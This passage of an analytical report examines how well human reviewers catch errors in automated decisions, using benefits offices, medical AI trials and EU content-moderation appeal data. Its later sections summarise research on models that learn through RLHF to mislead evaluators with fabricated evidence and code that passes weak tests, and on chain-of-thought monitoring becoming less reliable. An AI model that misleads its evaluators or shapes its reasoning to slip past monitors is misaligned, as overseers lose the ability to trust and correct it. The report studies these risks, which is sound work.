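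At Wolfe's miss rates, a more accurate machine still leaves far fewer people with a wrong decision, even though reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. In 10,000 decisions, a machine that is wrong half the time makes 5,000 errors, and reviewers miss 350 of them. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 errors, and reviewers miss 30. Each reviewer contributes much less with the better machine, though, and a catch rate measured on the worse machine would overestimate how many of the better machine's errors reviewers catch.

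Particular types of error can be much rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A caseworker who has learned to look for last year's tax record may usually catch that mistake but still miss one that turns up twice a year.

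Professionals show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers looking for road hazards. Part of the effect may be a motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that searchers sometimes get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. Searchers who are allowed to correct their last answer can catch such slips. A benefits office could easily apply this by holding letters overnight so that caseworkers can withdraw one. The delay would not help with targets that searchers never looked at, and eye-tracking studies have found misses of this kind too.

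Attempts to correct the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to answer more slowly. Only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. Institutions that plant known errors among real cases rely on a similar idea, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. More recent experiments have reduced the effect by raising searchers' motivation, which an employer could try, or by giving them false feedback, though that would be hard for an employer to defend.

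### Following wrong advice

In those searches nobody suggested an answer, but someone who reviews a denial sees the machine's answer first, which can lead to automation bias. In their 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to where people direct their attention, and found them among experts as well as novices. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which the error rate was around 55% even though the information needed to catch the mistake was available.

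In the best-known experiment on errors of commission, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the setup. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting how to rate each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

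| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the readers would have done with no advice. They also knew that no patient would suffer. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and treats the result as proof that readers are susceptible rather than an estimate of how susceptible they are. That caution seems right, but a lower error rate might not make the problem smaller, because people presumably trust a system more after it has been right a thousand times than after ten.

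A 2026 eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, examined errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes in the test.

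People may be no more gullible towards machines than towards each other. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, replacing the software's draft with a junior colleague's would not make the reviewer more sceptical.

Unlike the small experiments, the largest trial favoured AI support. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI support. AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse. This is compatible with the small experiments, because readers can do worse on every case where the machine is wrong, including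 the cancers it misses, and still do better overall if the machine is right often enough. Whether a person and an AI together beat either one alone is a separate question.

### Trained doctors and a flawed chatbot

In 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan tested what happens when a chatbot gives doctors wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

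Doctors who received error-free advice from a chatbot scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice was flawed in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. Since this averages over all six cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was probably nearer 28 points, assuming the two groups did equally well on the rest. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

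Two other studies found similar harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much more likely to make accurate decisions with correct AI support, but were less accurate with incorrect support than with none. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered once alone and again after seeing a model's response. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The confidence interval for that effect's odds ratio runs from 6 to nearly 5,900, which is too wide to show much beyond the effect's direction.

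Doctors don't always accept a chatbot's advice, however. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored about the same with GPT-4 as without it, even though the model alone scored far higher than they did. The physicians must have passed over a good deal of correct advice.

### Advice that fits what people already think

People may also show *selective adherence*, which means following a recommendation more readily when it matches their existing beliefs, including prejudices. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this with experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of how a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

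In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias in the sense of special deference to machines. The second, with 904 people, found the same and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a machine or a person.

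The two researchers then ran the experiment on 1,345 civil servants, whose behaviour matters most here, and the selective pattern did not appear. This was shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits in which an algorithm had played a part, and the researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination. That may be the explanation, or selective adherence may be less common or less stable than the second experiment implied. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) provides some independent support for selective adherence. It found that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement.

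The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment on oversight and discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The EDPS cites it for the finding that professionals follow fair and unfair systems equally. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good hire or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left out both attributes.

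In one experiment, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants, either alone or with one of two AI systems. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Most would have earned significantly more by consistently following either system than they did by making their own choices. Yet even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, participants who had an AI picked that person only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to disregard useful machine advice, rather than automation bias.

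Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women and Italians. So although they constantly overrode the machine, they did not do so where it was discriminating.

Gaudeul and colleagues also say that people overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Their regressions support this only in part. Personal preferences affected the choices, but by about the same amount with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. People seem to have brought their biases to the task, which isn't quite selective adherence.

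### What an override rate reveals

Return to the benefits office with 10,000 proposed denials, 200 of them wrong. Suppose its records show that caseworkers changed ten, an override rate of 0.1%. Even if all ten changes corrected a mistake, the caseworkers caught 10 of 200 errors, so their catch rate cannot exceed 5%. It will be lower if any of the ten changes spoiled a correct denial. In general:

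catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

The caseworkers would have to change at least 60 denials, or 0.6%, to reach the 30% catch rate at the start of this section. But an office that overrides 0.6% of denials hasn't necessarily reached that rate. The formula gives only the highest possible catch rate, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that people can override many decisions while correcting few errors.

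The inequality is also useful when nobody knows the error rate. If the office tells a regulator that its caseworkers catch 90% of mistakes and override 0.1% of denials, those figures imply that its software makes at most about 11 mistakes in 10,000 denials. The regulator can test this by having experts re-examine a sample. If they find an error rate near 2%, at least one of the office's numbers is wrong.

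Without an error rate, a low override rate is as ambiguous as the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén. Sánchez adds that it can also result from easy cases or a workflow that gives reviewers no chance to disagree. A high rate may come from people who are tired of alerts. One example is an American system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that about 88% of its alerts were false, so even a perfect clinician would have dismissed most of them. The system also missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, which an override rate can't capture because there was no alert to override. Similarly, an office that reviews only its denials won't find the benefit claims it wrongly approved.

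### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In 2022, Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can notice when an algorithm is wrong and override it. The evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. Green also argued that such policies do harm, because they make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt and give the agency and its supplier someone else to blame. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

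The first step of Green's argument is a little too strong if it means that human review achieves nothing, since sixty corrected denials matter to the people who receive them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* lists some successes, including child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. It also describes a new experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations. But Green's second step needs only a weaker version of the first. If the law permits a risky system *because* a person checks it, a catch rate of 30% is a serious problem, and an unknown catch rate is arguably worse. The Parliament Magazine article reaches a similar conclusion and calls for the law to require tests of oversight.

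Defenders of oversight reply that institutions have set it up badly and could improve it. The EDPS, for instance, suggests training people in a system's strengths and weaknesses, showing them the confidence level of each output, and designing screens that prompt critical thinking.

The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on this problem, and the flawed advice still misled them. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how much worse untrained doctors would have done. Experience on the job looks more promising than training. The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reach the right rating despite a wrong suggestion, although they still failed more than half the time.

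Green himself gives some support to the reply about workload. He told the *Financial Times* in February 2025 that overseers work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Lower caseloads ought to help people who are rushing, but they may do less for those who have time and don't use it well. Wolfe's searchers did no better when he forced them to slow down, and the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case.

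Interfaces that explain the machine's reasoning often don't improve human review. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of a biased answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

That last point may matter most for design. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps in mammography because a prompt marks a place on the image for the reader to check, while checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. If he is right, the housing-benefit caseworker needs the claimant's payslip and tax record side by side, with the dates highlighted, more than she needs a well-written explanation of the proposed refusal.

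### Skill without practice

If experience protects reviewers, it matters whether they can keep their skills while a machine does the work. *Deskilling* is the loss of ability through lack of practice. The World Economic Forum article describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when that lawyer stops noticing a strategic omission. By this argument, a better system weakens human oversight because people get less of the practice that reviewing depends on.

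The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. Sánchez searched the medical literature and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that spots adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The study looked only at colonoscopies the doctors performed without the AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

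A drop of six percentage points in three months is alarming if the AI caused it, but the study had no control group, so differences in the patients or the season might explain the drop. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or had got used to relying on a prompt, a habit they might lose quickly. These doctors were still performing colonoscopies themselves. People who only review get even less practice, so their performance might fall further, but this study isn't evidence of that.

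The usual remedy comes from aviation, where pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. The World Economic Forum article says institutions should require similar practice for knowledge workers. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform unaided, but notes that nobody knows how frequent these should be. The extra work seems manageable for a benefits office. If a claim takes six minutes from scratch and four with a draft, as assumed earlier, deciding one claim in ten unaided would take about 5% more of caseworkers' time.

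## When can a reviewer not judge a decision, even with enough time?

Lower caseloads and regular practice help caseworkers who could find a mistake if they looked properly. But even a rested, skilled and unhurried caseworker will miss some mistakes, because she lacks something the judgement depends on. This is usually called *opacity*, which covers three obstacles: the system's reasons may be hidden, the reviewer may not have the evidence the system used, or the task may exceed the reviewer's competence.

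### The same claim with something missing

In the earlier housing-benefit example, the software proposes to refuse the claimant because it has compared this year's income with last year's tax record. This time, the caseworker has a whole day to review the file.

Suppose the screen shows the claimant's form, payslips and tax record beside "Refuse, score 82", but gives no reasons. The caseworker can decide the claim again from the documents, and if the rules are clear she will probably get it right. But she can't tell what produced the 82, so she can't warn anyone about the faulty comparison. If the score is a prediction, such as the risk of fraud, she is worse off, because no rule would let her work out the right number from the documents and she can only compare the score with her own hunch.

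Now give her the reason and withhold the evidence. The screen says that the claimant's recorded income is €4,000 over the limit, but the tax record sits in another department's database, which she cannot open. The reasoning is perfectly valid if the figure is current. It isn't, and nothing on the screen has a date. She needs a login or a phone call, and rereading the screen gets her neither. (People who hear content moderation appeals have the same problem when a platform does not supply the disputed post.)

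Finally, suppose the caseworker has the reasons and all the evidence, but the claimant is self-employed. The software has calculated an income from two years of business accounts, which include depreciation and a loan from a brother. The caseworker can check the arithmetic but doesn't know whether the loan should count as income. A colleague with accounting training could settle that in twenty minutes, which is the colleague's value of L in the capacity inequality. L has no useful value for the caseworker, because she would have to learn accounting first. Some AI work may be too difficult for any available reviewer, and researchers are developing separate methods for supervising it.

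### Do explanations improve judgement?

The most common proposal is to have the system explain its output. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies had found explanations helpful only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team. There, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their score. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

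A later experiment with a language model gave much the same result. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

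Reviewers do better on some tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people abstract visual puzzles. They got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence stayed the same when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

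Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
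| Explanation written by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the AI's explanations, people scored higher than the AI, which scored 60%. They also scored 24 points higher than with the AI's answer alone. About two thirds of that gain came from following the AI when it was right, and one third from correcting it when it was wrong. The last column is roughly what a benefits office would call its catch rate. Even where that rate was highest, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Each condition had only 20 participants, so the exact percentages could easily be different in another sample.

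One plausible reason explanations help with logic questions and not with puzzles is that a reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question. This is a guess, and an experiment would be better evidence.

 That would fit the finding in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased "appropriate switching" by 12%.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a general sign that the AI was competent. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the explanation formats they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making reviewers answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they can accept the output.

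An explanation can help the caseworker if she has the tax record and knows how to check the explanation against it. If she can't open the record or doesn't understand the accounts, a fluent explanation may do harm, because it is more convincing than a bare score and she still can't check it.

### When training rewards approval

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate those ratings. The developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the reward model. If the raters approve wrong answers that sound right, this process rewards the first model for producing them.

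Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. They hired 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per question, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people check code. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

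| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' outputs were hardly more correct than before. Evaluators caught 52% of incorrect programs, down from about 70%, although they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The models now fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' few tests but failed the full set.

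This doesn't show that the task was beyond the evaluators' competence. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes. Other people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so people with enough time could evidently judge these questions.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection to the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward model for the passage questions never received the passage. Without that evidence, it could reward only how an argument sounded. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

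Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. That pattern also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, so the missing text can't fully explain it, though accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

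Wen and colleagues' figures still show that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. Chandna and colleagues agree that the general risk exists, and say the problem has already occurred in production systems trained on user feedback.

### Reasoning that a model writes out

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps may show a reviewer reasons that would otherwise be hidden. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring them for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way might be fragile.

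By the end of 2026 that warning looked justified. One AI system now typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

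OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing out the steps and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. Better basic training improves the ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the text. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

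A caseworker can still use written reasoning as a list of things to check. If it mentions the tax record, she can look at the date on the record. But the reasoning may leave out something that affected the refusal.

### What the person affected must be told

European law gives the claimant a right to an explanation too. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, so it did not seem to explain the refusal.

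The Court held that a person in CK's position can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding why it went against them.

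The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A benefits agency might tell our claimant that it would have approved her claim if her recorded income had been €4,000 lower. She would then know to ask where the income figure came from. A separate part of the same right of access lets her obtain the data itself and check it.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company making this argument must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

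The right belongs to the person affected, and the judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. It doesn't cover what an agency must show its own caseworkers. But an agency that has to explain a refusal to the claimant must first obtain the explanation, and it would be strange to keep it from the caseworker. The agency would also have to make sure the explanation is true, since CK could not have told from her letter alone how the company had really assessed her.

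### Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

Defenders of automated decisions reply that nobody can observe a caseworker's reasoning either. She may sincerely say that she refused a claim because of the income figure when she was really influenced by the claimant's accent. They argue that since we accept her decisions anyway, we shouldn't demand more from software.

This reply is partly right. Appeal bodies ask whether the stated reason, applied to the evidence, justifies the decision, and they can ask the same about a refusal that software produced. They don't need a full account of what happened in an official's brain. Software is even easier to test in one way, because an auditor can rerun a claim with only the income changed and see whether the result changes, whereas a caseworker can't be made to forget the file and decide it afresh.

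But a hidden fault in the software can affect every claim in the country, whereas a caseworker's hidden prejudice affects only the claims she handles. Prejudices also differ between caseworkers, which gives claimants some protection. So the comparison with people justifies tolerating some hidden reasons in a single case, but it doesn't justify an agency leaving the system untested.

A related reply is that we can judge decisions by their outcomes and ignore the reasons. Bank managers can see whether borrowers repay, and if they do, how the software chose them may not matter much. *RLHS* (2025) offers some support for this in training. Its human study found that a model trained with simulated hindsight was more useful to people than one trained with standard RLHF.

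But outcomes are often missing or misleading. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In Wen and colleagues' study, students checked outcomes directly by running the programs, but wrong programs passed because the students' tests were too few and too simple.

No later event proves that a benefit refusal was right. Whether it was depends on the rules and the claimant's circumstances, so the best available check is for an independent expert to decide the claim again. The expert can do this even when the software's reasons are hidden, but still needs the current tax record and has to know whether a loan from a brother counts as income.

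## What do appeals against content moderation show?

Social media platforms already reconsider millions of moderation decisions, although the same company usually makes both the first decision and the second. When a platform removes a post in the European Union, the user can appeal to the platform, and the largest platforms must publish how often they reverse their decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

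The Commission rightly presents the 50 million reversals as a gain for users, but in each case a platform could not or would not defend its original decision when somebody objected. The total doesn't measure how many wrong decisions still stand because nobody objected or because the second decision was wrong too.

### From a removed photograph to a court

In December 2025 a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a picture. The nipples were blurred, as Meta, Facebook's owner, requires.

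When a platform removes a post like this, it must send the user a *statement of reasons* and put a copy, without the post, in a public EU database. The user can then complain to the platform free of charge. If that fails, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user can also go to court at any point. In the photographer's case, one of these certified bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with Meta, which restored the picture in March 2026.

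Very few people appeal moderation decisions. The table combines database records for the second half of 2025 from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) with complaint totals for the same months, which Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiled from the platforms' reports.

| Stage | Cases, July to December 2025 | Decided against the platform |
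|---|---|---|
| Statements of reasons from eight large social platforms | 630 million | – |
| Internal complaints with a published outcome, all very large platforms | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Disputes submitted to out-of-court bodies | 14,989 | – |
| Disputes that those bodies decided | 7,770 | 85% |
| Lawsuits | Not in these reports | – |

The first two rows cover different sets of companies, since "very large platforms" (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) include shops and app stores. Even so, there was only about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, so for almost everyone the last review is the one done by the platform itself.

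Not all complaints come from people whose own posts or accounts were removed. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 2.3 million complaints about removed posts in the first half of 2025, 3.8 million about terminated accounts, and 1.9 million from people who had reported a post and objected when Facebook left it up. When Facebook reverses a decision in that last group, it takes the post down.

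### Reversal rates from 10% to 94%

The differences between companies are a good reason to doubt Maynard's claim that the reversal rate is the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate.

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not published |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
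| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 12% |

The online clothing shop SHEIN reverses 94% of the product removals that sellers appeal, but this doesn't show that 94% of all its removals are wrong. Sellers may appeal only when they can supply a missing document and get the listing back. YouTube's low rate is no easier to interpret. It could mean that YouTube rarely makes mistakes, that its users appeal everything, or that whoever reviews the appeals is reluctant to admit an error.

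There is some evidence against the flattering explanation. YouTube also reported the *precision* of its automated moderation of user content, which is the share of its enforcement decisions that were correct, and Trujillo and colleagues give the figure as about 86%. On YouTube's own numbers, then, its software is wrong about 14% of the time, while only 10% of complaints succeed. One would expect people with a good case to complain more than people without one, so the success rate ought to be the higher of the two. Either they don't, or the second review misses many of the mistakes, or the two numbers measure different things. (YouTube gave ranges for some of these indicators, so 86% is approximate.)

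### Who complains

The 60% reversal rate in the imaginary benefits office overstated its error rate fifteenfold because claimants chose which decisions to appeal. Facebook's report shows the same selection in real data, broken down by the rule each post allegedly violated.

| Reason for removal, first half of 2025 | Posts removed | Removals that drew a complaint | Complaints that succeeded | Removals restored after a complaint |
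|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| All removed posts | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

(The percentages are approximate, because some complaints concern posts that Facebook removed before January.)

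Facebook reversed 94% of appealed cybersecurity removals and 12% of appealed hateful conduct removals, but it restored about 2.5% of all removals in each category. The reversal rates differ because of who appeals. People who post malicious links for a living presumably don't bother, so the few appeals against cybersecurity removals come almost entirely from people with a good case. Users appeal hateful conduct removals eight times as often, usually without success.

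The last column is more useful than the reversal rate because it has all removals in the denominator. But it still leaves out every mistake that nobody contested. If each restoration corrects a real mistake, then

error rate = share of decisions reversed on complaint ÷ share of wrong decisions that users contest and win

Facebook restored 3.3% of removed posts after a complaint. If everyone whose post it wrongly removed had complained and won, its error rate would be 3.3%. If half of them had, it would be 6.6%, and if a quarter had, 13%. Complaint data can't show which rate is right because it leaves out the people who didn't complain.

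Meta writes that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restores". A platform may put a post back because its policy has changed or because it wants to avoid a dispute.

Max Davy, a former data scientist on a trust and safety team, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that platforms should publish accuracy measured on samples of their decisions. He points out that experts commissioned by Facebook recommended in 2019 that it publish such measures rather than rely on reversal rates alone. The DSA requires platforms to report counts of removals and complaints. It requires accuracy figures only for automated moderation, and platforms can largely choose how to measure it.

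In December 2025, Meta began publishing its measured precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and concludes that about one removal in ten was a mistake. If that error rate also held for Facebook in the EU, Facebook wrongly removed around 2.4 million posts there in the first half of 2025 and restored about 790,000 after complaints. Users would have successfully contested roughly one wrongful removal in three. This is a rough estimate, since Meta's measurement is worldwide and from a later quarter, but it is better than treating either 35% or 3.3% as the error rate.

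### Does TikTok's 97.6% hold up?

According to Social Media Today, TikTok says its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. It says 97.6% of those decisions were "confirmed as correct", which implies an error rate of 2.4%.

The complaint figures seem at first to support this. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million. Its transparency report lists 259 million actions it took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The reversals equal 2.8% of those actions, which is close to 2.4%.

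The match is suspicious. By the formula above, 2.8% would equal the error rate only if nearly everyone TikTok wronged had complained and won, and no platform comes close to that. And if only 2.4% of the actions were wrong, TikTok reversed more decisions than it got wrong.

A more likely explanation is that TikTok calculates its accuracy from reversals. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report September 2023* based its error rate of 6% on the videos and advertisements that TikTok reinstated after an appeal. Three months later, TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* defined the error rate as the proportion of videos and advertisements where TikTok had overturned the original decision, and gave a rate of 1.4%. TikTok had also widened the range of automated actions that it counted, so the software may not have improved.

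If TikTok still uses such a definition, the agreement between 2.4% and 2.8% is circular, because both numbers mostly count successful complaints. A decision that nobody contests would count as correct. TikTok may have switched to independent checks of a random sample since 2023. If so, its 97.6% would be real evidence, but TikTok would need to explain why it reversed so many decisions.

The 2.8% is fragile anyway, as it depends on which of TikTok's totals one divides by.

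| Denominator | Actions | 7.1 million reversals as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative actions in TikTok's transparency report | 259 million | 2.8% |
| The same actions in the EU database | 169 million | 4.2% |
| Pieces of content removed | 112 million | 6.4% |

The first two totals should be identical. The third is smaller, presumably because TikTok's actions include lesser restrictions, such as keeping a video out of its recommendations. The 7.1 million may also include restored accounts and successful complaints about posts TikTok had left up, as Facebook's complaints do, and neither belongs in an estimate of wrongful removals.

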